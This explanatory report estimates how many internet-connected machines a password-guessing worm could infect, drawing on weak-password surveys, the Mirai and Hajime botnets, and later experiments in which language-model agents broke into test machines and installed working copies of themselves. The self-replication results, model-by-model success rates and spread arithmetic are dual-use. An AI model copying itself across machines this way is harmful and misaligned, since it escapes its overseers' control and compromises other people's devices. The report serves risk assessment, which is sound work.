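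Weak passwords on home devices were also more common in some regions than in others. Fewer than 17 percent of TP-Link routers in North America had a weak web password, compared with nearly half in Eastern Europe. Among devices that offered Telnet, weak logins were about 12 times as common in Central Asia as in East Asia. If Japan is typical of East Asia, its figures may understate how common weak passwords are in the rest of the world.

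Avast's customers are not a random sample either. They had all installed antivirus software on a Windows computer, and nobody knows whether such people are more careful than average. The software also flags weak passwords, so some customers had probably fixed theirs before the researchers counted. More than a quarter of the homes were in Eastern Europe, where weak router passwords were common, and this raises the worldwide figure.

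### Companies and cloud systems

There is no comparable count for companies. The main evidence comes from investigations of break-ins, which suggests that passwords have become less important as a way in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. Attackers first got in by abusing credentials in 13 percent of cases and by exploiting software flaws in 31 percent. The credential figure fell partly because Verizon changed its categories. It now counts pretexting, in which an attacker tricks someone with an invented story, separately, according to Security Point Break (2026).

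Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found a similar pattern. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Attackers got in through software flaws in 32 percent of intrusions and, according to SecurityWeek, through stolen credentials in 9 percent.

Multiplying any of these percentages by a number of machines would be a mistake. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) attributes 47.1 percent of incidents in the first half of 2025 to weak or missing credentials, and 27.2 percent in the second half. The share could have fallen this much even if there were just as many weak passwords as before. If the first half had 100 incidents, 47 of them through weak credentials, and more break-ins through other routes then raised the total to 173, those 47 would make up only 27 percent. Google Cloud suggests that safer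 default settings may have removed easy ways in, which is plausible, but the shares fit either explanation.

A share also depends on which cases the investigators see and what they count as a credential problem. In the same report, attackers exploited "identity issues" in 83 percent of the incidents that Mandiant handled on major cloud platforms. That figure includes cases in which attackers deceived staff over the phone or used access tokens stolen from other companies, few of which a stronger password would have prevented.

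Breach figures also don't count machines, since a single breach may involve one laptop or ten thousand servers. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. A camera that joins a botnet and floods a website usually exposes no data, so it would not appear in the figures. A machine with a weak password that nobody has attacked yet doesn't appear either, although it belongs in N.

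Passwords matter more once an attacker is inside than for the initial break-in, though two vendors report Verizon's figures differently. Descope, which sells login software, reports that credential abuse was the first step in 13 percent of the breaches Verizon studied and occurred at some stage in 39 percent. SpyCloud, another vendor, gives 39 percent for the use of stolen credentials in only one category of breach, system intrusions.

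SpyCloud also quotes a figure from Verizon that comes closer to measuring prevalence. In Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing company logins, 4 percent of user accounts have a password that has already leaked elsewhere. People are more than four times as likely to use a leaked password as a technically weak one, so less than 1 percent of accounts have a weak one. But these are percentages of accounts, not machines. An account might give access to one laptop or to every server in the company, and an outsider may have no way of reaching any of them.

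In June 2026, a researcher found an open server that held a large number of logins for Fortinet equipment, which many companies use as firewalls. Attackers had already checked that the logins worked, according to NTT Security. Many stolen passwords would have been hard to guess, so a collection like this lets its owner take over machines that a password-guessing worm could not.

### Why the counts are uncertain

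Internet providers often change a home connection's address, so a scan that lasts for weeks can count the same device twice. It can also miss a device that is switched off when the scan reaches it. Each scan by Cui and Stolfo took about four weeks and covered the addresses two or three times, which finds more devices but makes double counting more likely. When they rechecked 102,896 vulnerable devices after four months, only 54,429 were still publicly accessible. The rest may have gone offline, moved to other addresses or gained protection. Kumar and colleagues limited the problem by comparing their two datasets on a single day.

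Honeypots push the count up. These are decoy machines that security researchers set up to imitate vulnerable devices, letting attackers log in so that the researchers can watch what they do. A scan counts a good decoy as a real device with a weak password. Cui and Stolfo tried a password only after recognising a particular model, which would have screened out crude decoys but not careful imitations, and they made no separate correction for decoys. Decoys matter less inside homes, where hardly anyone would install one.

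Existing infections lower the survey count. Mirai and its descendants switch off Telnet on a device they infect, to keep other malware out. A survey that tests Telnet logins then misses the device, although its weak password may still be in place. A NICT study, *パスワード設定不備の IoT 機器における悪用リスクの実態解明* (2024), points out that the devices NOTICE finds are therefore probably not yet infected with Mirai. The study aimed to explain why they were still uninfected when Mirai had been spreading for so long. Some may accept the password but be unable to run the malware, which would put them in the third count but not the fourth.

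Adding the infected machines back into the count is difficult because NOTICE looks only for Mirai. It found at most 1,011 infected addresses on any day in April 2025. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) found that by March 2026, only about 30 percent of the Japanese machines sending Telnet probes appeared to be infected with Mirai. The others were also compromised, but a search for Mirai would miss them.

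Outside scans also miss the devices behind home routers. A worm searching from the internet can't reach those devices either, so leaving them out is an error only if the aim is to count every weak password. Once a device in the home is infected, the worm can reach the devices around it. N then depends on where the attacker already is, and the classic models have no term for that.

The last difficulty is that trying a password on someone else's machine is a crime in many countries, though researchers can usually count login pages without much legal risk. Most public scans therefore stop at the second of the four counts. Cui and Stolfo considered their work legal in the United States, but they acknowledged an ethical debate about it and left out military networks. They also removed any network whose operator asked them to, but only 14 did, so this had almost no effect on the total. A more serious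 result of the legal limits is that the best current figures come from one country, which has been warning the owners of weak devices since 2019.

### A range for N

These studies imply the following worldwide totals of machines that would accept a weak login from a password-guessing worm starting on the open internet.

| Evidence | Date | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| NOTICE, from Eto | 2025 | 380,000 |
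| First worldwide scan by Cui and Stolfo | 2010 | 540,000 |
| Later scans by Cui and Stolfo | after 2010 | 1.1 million |
| TP-Link routers, from Kumar and colleagues | 2018–2019 | 2.6 million |

The first row assumes that the 3.2 billion addresses scanned in 2010 have as many weak devices per address as Japan does now. The last row assumes a billion homes like those in the Avast data and includes only one manufacturer's routers.

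A separate measurement supports a figure towards the lower end. On 1 January 2019, Kumar and colleagues checked which of about 500,000 homes were sending probes across the internet, a common sign of infection. About 210 were probing for Telnet, the service that Mirai used. At that rate, a billion homes would include about 420,000 doing the same. Attackers already controlled the machines sending these probes, so these machines meet the strictest of the four definitions, although some may have been infected through a software flaw instead of a password. Mirai held several hundred thousand devices in 2016.

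A reasonable range for N is 100,000 to 3 million, and the most likely value is about half a million. The NOTICE data support the lower end if only about a quarter of the devices that accept a login can run the attacker's program, which would reduce the estimate from 380,000 to 100,000. That fraction is a guess, but it is hard to rule out because there were many devices that Mirai never infected. The data from homes support the upper end. They are nearly eight years old, but they cover regions where weak passwords are much more common than in Japan. The worldwide scans by Cui and Stolfo fall in between, but they are too old to settle the question.

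Across this range, the infection rate of a worm that picked addresses at random would vary by a factor of 30, which could decide whether it spreads at all. The worm would have to try about 43,000 addresses to find one susceptible machine if N is 100,000, but only about 1,400 if N is 3 million.

The range applies only to attackers who guess passwords from outside. N would be much smaller for an agent that had to run its own model on each machine, and larger for an attacker already inside homes. At the rate in the Avast data, 100 million homes would contain nearly 8 million TP-Link routers with a weak web password, but only other devices in the same home can easily reach each router. The published data do not support even a rough estimate of how many company machines accept a reused or stolen password.

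## What did earlier password-guessing worms achieve?

Several worms have spread by guessing passwords, and the number of machines they controlled gives a check on N that does not depend on surveys. Surveys count machines that accept a login, while a botnet includes only machines that also ran the attacker's program.

The earliest example is the Morris worm, released in November 1988 by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University. On each machine it entered, the worm guessed users' passwords and then tried the same logins on other machines where those people had accounts. It also exploited flaws in widely used programs. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. That number began as a rough guess, and it doesn't separate infections through passwords from the rest.

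Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, is much better evidence. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) covers seven months of its activity. For nearly four of those months, Mirai spread mainly by logging in with factory-set usernames and passwords.

### How Mirai spread and how researchers counted it

Each device infected with Mirai tried random internet addresses. When it found one that offered Telnet, it tried ten logins picked at random from a built-in set of 62. If a login worked, the device reported it to a central server, and a separate program called a loader logged in and installed Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues call Mirai "worm-like", since the operator's loader carried out every infection. But the infected devices did the searching, so the search sped up as the botnet grew, which matches an assumption of the epidemic models.

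The main instrument was a network telescope, a block of addresses on which researchers record all incoming traffic. It covered 4.7 million addresses, or about one in 900 of all IPv4 addresses. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because each contained a number that matched the target's address, where ordinary software would use a random number. The telescope received 116.2 billion probes with this match in seven months, whereas chance alone would have produced about 86.

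They came from 55.4 million addresses, about 90 times the largest number of devices that Mirai infected at once. Because home connections change addresses, the researchers instead counted the devices probing at the start of each hour, and treated a device as gone after 20 minutes without a probe.

### Mirai's growth

The table compares Mirai's size with a logistic curve that starts from one device and levels off at N = 300,000. Early on, the curve doubles every 75 minutes, Mirai's published doubling time.

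| Time | Devices infected with Mirai | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2016, after one minute | 834 | 1 |
| After ten minutes | 11,000 | 1 |
| After 20 hours | 64,500 | 54,000 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 | 300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 | 300,000 |

The curve comes close at 20 hours, but this probably doesn't show that the model is accurate. Growth from one device to 64,500 takes about 16 doublings, which over 20 hours means one every 75 minutes. The published doubling time therefore looks like an average over the first day, and it doesn't describe how Mirai grew at any point in it.

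On the morning Mirai began to spread, a single rented server searched the internet for about two hours. Some 40 minutes after it stopped, hundreds of devices began probing the internet within the same minute. The operator had probably collected working logins during the search and then infected those devices in one batch. The number of infected devices took the rest of the first 20 hours to grow from 11,000 to 64,500, an average doubling time of nearly eight hours. Code Red infections doubled more than ten times as fast.

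Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the devices had little computing power and slow connections, that a few guesses often missed the right login, or that the loader could not keep up. The formula for β gives an idea of how much the first two matter. Most infected devices sent less than 250 bytes of probes per second, and 250 bytes is enough to probe about six addresses. At that rate, with 300,000 susceptible devices on the internet, an infected device would find 1.5 of them an hour. If each accepts only one of the 62 logins, ten guesses succeed about one time in six, so β is 0.24 per hour and the doubling time is just under three hours.

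That is still well below eight. The loader may account for some of the gap, and N may have been below 300,000 in August. The same formula came within 25% of the fitted rate for Code Red, but it seems to overestimate Mirai's speed by a factor of two or three. This is a reason to treat calculated infection rates for password worms as upper estimates.

### Why Mirai levelled off

Under the logistic model, Mirai would have infected 90 percent of its 300,000 targets by the second day. It actually took about seven weeks to reach its plateau, with a second phase of rapid growth in mid-September. New versions of Mirai with more passwords appeared between early August and the end of September. A longer password list raises N, the number of devices the worm can infect, which the logistic model holds constant, so a single S-shaped curve can't fit both phases.

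The plateau does look like the result of the worm running out of targets. At the end of September the source code became public, and competing operators started their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues later identified 33 groups of control servers. From November on, they found 48 new sets of logins, and their samples contained 371 different passwords, compared with 46 in the published code. Yet the total number of infected devices did not grow, apart from a jump in late November that had another cause. One group that kept adding passwords ranked only 19th of the 33, measured by how often its servers' names were looked up at a large American internet provider. The group that ranked first had made no visible changes.

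Lookups at one provider are a crude measure of size, and all these groups were competing for the same devices. Still, the data suggest that a short list of factory logins already worked on most of the devices that any list could open. An agent that guesses more cleverly may therefore gain fewer devices than the length of its password list implies.

Competition from other malware also lowered the count of Mirai infections. Once installed, Mirai shut down rival malware and closed the ports (the numbered entrances through which a machine accepts connections) that Mirai had used to get in. Other malware did the same to Mirai. Competition between Mirai operators didn't change the total, because the telescope counted both operators' devices. But it didn't count devices held by unrelated malware, so N for password-guessing worms in general was larger than Mirai's plateau.

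Mirai also lost a device whenever someone restarted it. Like Code Red, Mirai existed only in working memory, so restarting removed it. The device kept the same password and could be infected again, as in the SIS model.

By the end of February 2017, the botnet had shrunk from its plateau to about 100,000 devices. Three internet providers, serving Colombia, Vietnam and Latin America more widely, accounted for 30 percent of the decline. At Telefónica Colombia, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5 percent. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that some providers acted against Mirai, since device owners acting separately would be unlikely to cause such a steep fall in one network.

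The best estimate is that factory passwords alone gave Mirai 200,000 to 300,000 devices at a time. The figure often quoted as Mirai's size, 600,000 devices at the end of November, is not evidence about passwords, because on 26 November versions of Mirai began exploiting a flaw in the remote-management service of home routers. Several European providers then appeared among the most infected networks, but dropped back by 10 December. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers were among those hit, had sent its routers an automatic update.

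The botnet behind the illegal Internet Census of 2012 supports a number of that size, since it had about 420,000 devices.

### Which devices Mirai infected

Most of the Mirai-infected devices that the researchers could identify were security cameras, digital video recorders and home routers. To identify them, the researchers matched infected addresses with replies that a separate internet scan had recorded within 20 minutes of a Mirai probe. Only 31.5 percent of the replies could be used to identify the type or maker of the device, and the mix of devices varied by service. Cameras or recorders accounted for 37 percent of replies from encrypted web pages, where very few came from anything else recognisable, while routers accounted for half of the replies from file-transfer services. The data therefore show which kinds of device were common, but not their exact shares.

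A few companies' design choices had a large effect. The passwords pointed to 84 device types or makers, but most of the infected devices that the researchers could identify came from a few makers, including Dahua, Huawei and ZTE.

The infections were also concentrated geographically, with 41.5 percent of them in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam on 21 September 2016. Colombia had 1.7 percent of the world's devices that offered Telnet before the outbreak, but 14 percent of Mirai's infections. China had 22.5 percent of the Telnet devices and 6.5 percent of the infections. An estimate of N based on the number of open Telnet services would have been far too low for Colombia relative to China, because the number of infections depended on how many devices still had a factory login.

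### Hajime, a botnet with no central server

Mirai's operators sent their commands from central servers, which police or a hosting company can take offline. Edwards and Profetis (2016) described Hajime, a worm that also used default Telnet logins but had no central server. Infected devices got instructions and program updates from one another, and they found one another through the public network that the file-sharing system BitTorrent uses to locate files.

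This design also let outsiders count the botnet's devices. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019), joined the same network and listed Hajime's devices every 16 minutes from late January to the end of May 2018. Each copy of Hajime creates its own cryptographic key when it starts, so the researchers could count keys instead of addresses, which change.

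Until late March, Hajime held steady at about 40,000 devices, far fewer than Mirai had in 2016. Even this count overstates how many devices Hajime infected by guessing passwords, because by then it had also begun exploiting several software flaws. Its operator then added an exploit for a flaw in MikroTik routers. The average number of active devices rose from about 43,000 in the last hour of 24 March to 71,000 in the first hour of 25 March, and passed 93,000 a day later. It peaked at 95,746 in May, after Hajime began exploiting another router flaw, and was back at 42,000 by the end of that month.

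Hajime and Mirai gained large numbers of devices through a new flaw within days and lost most of them within weeks. Devices infected through weak passwords stayed in the botnets longer. A likely reason is that a router company can fix a flaw for all its customers with one update, while somebody has to change each weak password separately.

The number of keys gives a rough estimate of how often devices dropped out. Herwig and colleagues recorded 10.5 million keys in 126 days, or about 84,000 a day, while the botnet had between 40,000 and 95,000 devices most of the time. On average, then, a device left the botnet once or twice a day, and Hajime had to keep infecting devices at that rate merely to stay the same size. (Some updates to Hajime also gave devices new keys, so the true rate is a little lower.)

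This helps to explain Mirai's plateau. If 100,000 devices are susceptible, an infected device trying six addresses per second finds about 12 of them a day and gets into two. At a removal rate of one to two per day, Mirai would break even with between 50,000 and 100,000 susceptible devices. It would die out with fewer, and with more it would grow until only 50,000 to 100,000 remained uninfected. A plateau of 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices then implies that N, the total number of susceptible devices, was between 250,000 and 400,000.

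That is a little below the half million that surveys suggest, and devices held by rival malware could account for the difference. By the same calculation, a worm that tried a tenth as many addresses as Mirai, with the same chance of getting in and the same removal rate, would need 500,000 to 1 million susceptible devices to keep spreading.

The calculation applies Hajime's removal rate to Mirai, which infected many of the same kinds of device a year and a half earlier. It also uses one constant rate for all devices. In one ten-day period without updates to the main program, half of Hajime's devices lasted less than 5.6 hours, but 18 percent lasted more than a day. If they had all dropped out at the same constant rate, only 5 percent would have lasted that long. Devices that rarely drop out could sustain a botnet at a somewhat smaller N than the one calculated.

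It is also uncertain why the devices dropped out. Herwig and colleagues suspected that they restarted and were then reinfected, and cited research in which home routers restarted about once a day in developing countries and once a month in developed ones. But Hajime's devices in the United States generally disappeared sooner than those in India or Brazil, the opposite of what one would expect from that research.

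Herwig and colleagues considered several ways to shut Hajime down and found none satisfactory. Fixing every device was unrealistic because they came from so many manufacturers. Interfering with the part of BitTorrent's network that Hajime used would have harmed ordinary file-sharing, and blocking the infected addresses would have cut off innocent people who shared them. At the time of the study, Hajime had never attacked anyone, and its author claimed in messages that the aim was to secure devices. The author could have changed Hajime's behaviour quickly, since most infected devices switched to a new version of the main program within about a day.

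### Botnets that still guess passwords

New botnets in 2026 still guess passwords, but they exploit software flaws too. In March, researchers at the security company Fortinet found one called C0XMO, which guesses weak logins for Telnet and its encrypted successor, SSH. It also exploits a flaw in DD-WRT, a replacement operating system for home routers, according to ASCII.jp's *DD-WRTルーターの脆弱性を悪用 新型ボットネット「C0XMO」の感染手口とは* (2026), a Japanese edition of Fortinet's report. C0XMO is a variant of Gafgyt, a malware family older than Mirai that originally tried only 14 passwords.

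C0XMO removes rival malware, as Mirai did, but unlike Mirai it installs itself to run again after a restart. Where this works, restarting a device no longer removes the infection, so the removal rate should be lower than in 2016 and the botnet should be able to survive with fewer susceptible devices.

In August, Fortinet described a second botnet, Evooo1Bot, which has been active since July and takes its attack code from Mirai. Poireault (2026) reports in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* that the botnet can guess SSH passwords, and that Fortinet discovered it through attempts to exploit ten known flaws, the oldest from 2007. Evooo1Bot can turn a device into a proxy, which passes on other people's traffic so that it seems to come from the device's owner. An intruder can also use the proxy to reach the network behind the device.

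These reports show that attackers still find guessing passwords worthwhile ten years after Mirai. They don't include the number of devices infected by either botnet, or the share infected through guessed passwords rather than software flaws, so they can't narrow the range for N.

### Why the largest botnets are not evidence about passwords

The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026 consist mostly of cheap TV boxes that run Android, and their size does not show how far a password-guessing worm can spread. BADBOX 2.0 infected more than 10 million devices, according to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). That is 20 times the most likely value of N. HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* gives a much lower count of more than 1 million. Google attributes the infections to malware that was on the devices before anyone bought them, and HUMAN adds that some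 owners infected their devices by downloading apps from unofficial stores, neither of which involves guessing a password.

Its successor, BADBOX 3.0, came to light in November 2026. Udinmwen's *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests* (2026) reports that some boxes arrive already infected. According to ThreatRoundup's 2026 article on the botnet, HUMAN's researchers linked the malware to a Chinese electronics maker, partly through an app installed at the factory. That month, Google and its partners took down a related botnet, XCPE. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that a device manufacturer built and ran it on purpose to make money.

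The evidence about GreedyRat is less complete. Researchers at XLab, part of the Chinese security company Qianxin, caught the first sample in July 2026 (Turing, *Greedyrat Turns Android TV Boxes Into a Money-Printing Cloud Phone Farm*, 2026). GreedyRat's operators sell the internet connections of infected Android TV boxes through services that pay people to share their bandwidth. One of the operators' accounts showed more than 450,000 active nodes on 28 September, though this figure may count some boxes more than once (ThreatRoundup, *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market*, 2026). *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives an estimate of more than 100,000 a day.

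XLab confirmed only one way GreedyRat reached the boxes, a software update from a box's own maker. The team could not tell whether the maker was involved or someone had broken into its update server. There may be other routes, possibly including password guessing, but nobody has published evidence that GreedyRat guesses passwords.

Vo1d, another TV-box botnet, also has a partly unknown origin. It peaked at just under 1.6 million devices in January 2025 and later fell to about 800,000, according to heise online's *New version of Vo1d botnet on hundreds of thousands of devices*. XLab suspects that manufacturers cooperated with criminals or that owners installed infected streaming software. Even if a third of the devices at the peak had been infected through password guessing, which nothing in the report suggests, the total would be close to the half million already estimated for N.

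Some owners unknowingly add their own boxes to such a network. Krebs (2025), in *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?*, describes a $400 box sold through large American retailers. To get the free films and sports that attract buyers, the owner has to replace Google's app store with an unofficial one. The streaming apps from that store then pass strangers' traffic through the owner's home connection. A strong password would not prevent this, because the owner installs the software.

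## How well do self-replicating agents spread in experiments?

Mirai and Hajime ran fixed programs, so their history can't show how fast an agent would spread if it had to work out each step. Researchers have begun to measure this in closed test networks. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench, a set of tasks that each cover one part of self-replication. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. In 2026, three teams reported agents that completed every step of self-replication in at least some trials, but only on machines the researchers had left vulnerable.

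### A week among 33 vulnerable machines

The most detailed results come from Guan and colleagues (June 2026). They built 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and small devices, and planted at least one weakness on each. They started a single agent on an attacking machine and left it alone for seven days. Over 15 such runs, the agent and its copies took administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and started a working copy on 20.4. The chain of copies typically reached five generations, and the longest reached seven.

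The 23.1 machines make up 70 percent of the 33 in the network, and the machines with a working copy of the worm make up 62 percent. Guan and colleagues give the first figure as 73.8 percent, but that is the share of the 31.3 machines on which the worm had correctly identified the weakness. The counts look reliable, because the team had separate software check the machines directly instead of relying only on the logs of a worm that sometimes rewrote its own code.

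Most individual attempts failed. The worm recognised the planted weakness in 82 percent of attempts and gained administrator control in 44 percent. Once it controlled a machine, it started a copy there 88 percent of the time, helped by installation tools the researchers had written. If the 44 percent covers all attempts, the chance of getting from a fresh target to a running copy was 39 percent. If it covers only attempts in which the worm had recognised the weakness, the chance was 32 percent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts it at about 37 percent. The worm still got into most of the network because other copies tried again where one had failed.

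These rates also suggest that the worm was slow. To take over 23.1 machines at 44 percent per attempt, it needed about 53 attempts, or 64 if the 44 percent leaves out failures at the first stage. It made these attempts over a week, while growing from one copy to about 20. On average, each copy made less than one attempt a day, although some may have had nothing left to attack towards the end.

A real worm of this design might be slower still, as the researchers acknowledge. To run several tests at once, they supplied the model from a shared pool of graphics processors, so the worm never had to set up a model on a captured machine before continuing. In a separate test with graphics processors attached to the target machines, the worm installed the model and started a copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

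The number of infected machines grew roughly in a straight line at first, then more slowly as the machines left were the hardest to enter. If every copy had infected new machines at the same rate, growth should have sped up early on, so the straight line may mean that extra copies helped little. But in a network of 33 machines, a worm runs short of easy targets after three or four doublings, and averaging 15 runs smooths out any burst of growth within a single run. An experiment would need a much larger network to show whether agents spread exponentially, as the epidemic models assume.

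The network had no antivirus or intrusion-detection software, and nobody was defending it. Guan and colleagues state that their results don't measure the worm's ability to find rare targets or to survive while defenders look for it. They say these limits apply to their prototype and not to this kind of threat, and that they deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that such a worm can exist, but it doesn't help much in estimating how far one would spread. Every machine in it could be broken into, whereas in Japan only about one exposed device in 1,500 accepts a weak password. An agent's progress there would depend heavily on how long it spent on each of the other devices before giving up, which the experiment could not measure.

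The mix of machines also favoured the worm, because five of the 33 counted as having a graphics processor that could run the model. Such processors are common in data centres and research clusters, but hardly any of the routers, cameras and video recorders that accept default passwords have one. A worm that spread among those devices could end up with many copies of the agent but very few machines to run the model for them.

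### How the worm did with passwords

Guan and colleagues also report results for five categories of attack, including attacks on credentials. The worm recognised credential weaknesses 81.2 percent of the time, about the same as its overall rate. Its success rate in exploiting them was lower, somewhere between 34 and 49 percent, a range that also covers attacks on web applications and Windows accounts. In the two easiest categories, it succeeded 63 and 72 percent of the time.

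The researchers called credential attacks "inherently hit-or-miss" because the worm often needed a password that was stored on a different machine. If it had not yet captured that machine, or had overlooked the password there, it could not get in. The planted weaknesses included default logins, but this explanation suggests that the credential attacks mostly tested whether the worm could find and reuse passwords. The result is therefore better evidence about reused passwords inside a company than about default logins on the open internet.

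A copy's chance of success can also rise during an outbreak, because each captured machine may hold passwords for others. The classic models don't include this effect.

The agent's success rate with credentials was two to three times Mirai's one in six, but Mirai could search far more quickly. A device infected with Mirai would have got into about two others a day even if only 100,000 devices on the whole internet had been susceptible. A copy of Guan and colleagues' worm made less than one attempt a day in a network where every machine was susceptible.

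The comparison puts the agent at some disadvantage, because many of its targets were harder to enter than a camera with a factory password. An agent that faced only default logins would presumably work faster, but it would have to be much faster to keep up with Mirai, and it would have less opportunity to adapt.

### How much depends on the model

Guan and colleagues used a single model from 2025 that was small enough to run on one graphics processor. Palisade Research compared several models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026. Each agent had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, extract login details, and start a model there with a copy of its own instructions.

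| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen | 6–19% |

Qwen models are made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download their weights. The smaller Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, did better than the larger one, with 122 billion. The smaller model is also newer, which may have mattered more than size.

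Two of the four planted flaws were SQL injection and server-side template injection, in which an attacker gets a website to treat typed text as a command. The others were a way around a check based on a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) and broken access control, which means that the site fails to check who is allowed to do what. None of these is a weak password, and the agent used login details only after it had broken in and found them. The success rates therefore don't measure how often an agent could log in through a weak password, but they do suggest how often an agent that has found a way in can go on to copy itself.

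At a success rate of 33 percent, R0 exceeds 1 only if each copy makes more than three attempts on vulnerable machines before somebody removes it. At 6 percent, each copy has to make about 17 attempts, which would take more than two weeks at the pace of Guan and colleagues' worm.

The highest rate, 81 percent, applies only to the first generation. The agent could not copy the weights of Claude Opus 4.6, which runs on computers that Anthropic and its partners control, so it installed Qwen instead. If the new copy relies on Qwen, its attacks succeed at Qwen's rate. An operator could keep using Opus for every attack, but would then depend on the model's provider.

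Within 12 months, the success rate on this task rose from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's, according to Casanova-Mazet, a commentator quoted by Live Science. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the figures in the table are probably out of date.

A common objection to this kind of worm is that model files are large, which makes them slow to transfer and easy to notice. At the common two bytes per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen takes up 54 gigabytes. Sending that over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 72 minutes, while the entire Slammer worm fitted into one small packet. Even compressed, the model would take up at least several gigabytes.

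The objection is strong for home connections but weaker inside a data centre, where links are much faster and large transfers are normal. It also applies less to the worm built by Guan and colleagues, which sent only the agent program to small devices. A worm could also download the file from a public site instead of copying it from victim to victim, but each new machine would still have to receive the same amount of data.

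### Copying to cheap devices

Anthropic's October 2026 study examined whether a worm could do without data centres and powerful graphics processors. Zhou and Freeman ran separate experiments on different parts of this problem.

One of these studies tested whether a small model could set up another on unfamiliar hardware. A 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen had to get the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 running on nine types of machine. It succeeded on eight, according to 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the study. This matters for N because an agent that could adapt its program to each device might take over some that accept a weak password but could not run Mirai. However, the nine types included an Apple Mac and a machine with an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about cameras and routers.

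Another experiment came closest to testing spread, using eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed all the steps. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. 差评 counts 39 successful installations and one failure.

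Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. The AI Security Institute had warned in RepliBench that success on every separate task would not guarantee success on the whole. Small models did improve when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Such notes could also raise an agent's infection rate during an outbreak.

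Critics thought the tests showed much less than Anthropic's headline suggested. Gregory Kurtzer, who had objected that the machines required no login, also pointed out that the researchers launched the agents with their own software and explicitly told them to spread. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises Kurtzer as saying that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, was more sympathetic, calling the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

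Zhou and Freeman conceded several of these points when they published the study. They describe the success rate as an upper bound on how well a worm would do in the real world, because the machines had an open port that required no login. They also say the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it. Saxton (2026) quotes their statement "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

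The most serious limitation is that the attacking model, GLM-5.2, ran on a separate server. It installed Llama 3.1 on the machines it infected, so they did not hold a copy of the model that had infected them. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread, a weakness that a worm without a data centre is supposed to avoid. On this point, Kurtzer is right that the experiment did not demonstrate full self-replication.

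The objection about instructions matters less here, since how far a worm spreads doesn't depend on whether someone told it to. The open port matters more because it removed the login from the infection rate, so the 39 successes in 40 show only how reliably GLM-5.2 could install a model when no login was required. To estimate the spread through passwords, multiply that rate by the share of machines whose login the agent can get past, which is tiny for devices on the open internet.

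Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, based on extending the trend in small models' scores on the ECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks. These scores have risen by 13.7 points a year, according to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026). "Small" here means up to about 30 billion parameters, roughly the most a group of TV boxes could hold.

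The researchers call the date a rough estimate. Its weakest point is probably the assumption that two models with the same score on a general index are equally good at replication. Small models can already do most of the separate steps, but they can't reliably get through a long series of them without a serious mistake. A small model could reach GLM-5.2's score and still lack that reliability. A model slightly below GLM-5.2's level might also be good enough, in which case the date is too late.

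### How fast a model runs on TV boxes

Even a small model that was capable enough would have to run on the devices it infected. Anthropic's 15 TV boxes, with 4 gigabytes of memory each, ran their pieces of the model (a version of Google's Gemma 4) one after another. They spent much of their time waiting, and together they produced 0.39 tokens per second. (A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word.)

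At that speed the model produces about 34,000 tokens a day. If an agent needs 500 tokens to consider a result and write its next command, each step takes 21 minutes, and the agent can take 67 steps a day. Guan and colleagues' agent took dozens of steps per target. At 50 steps per target, an agent running on the boxes would need about 18 hours for each new device.

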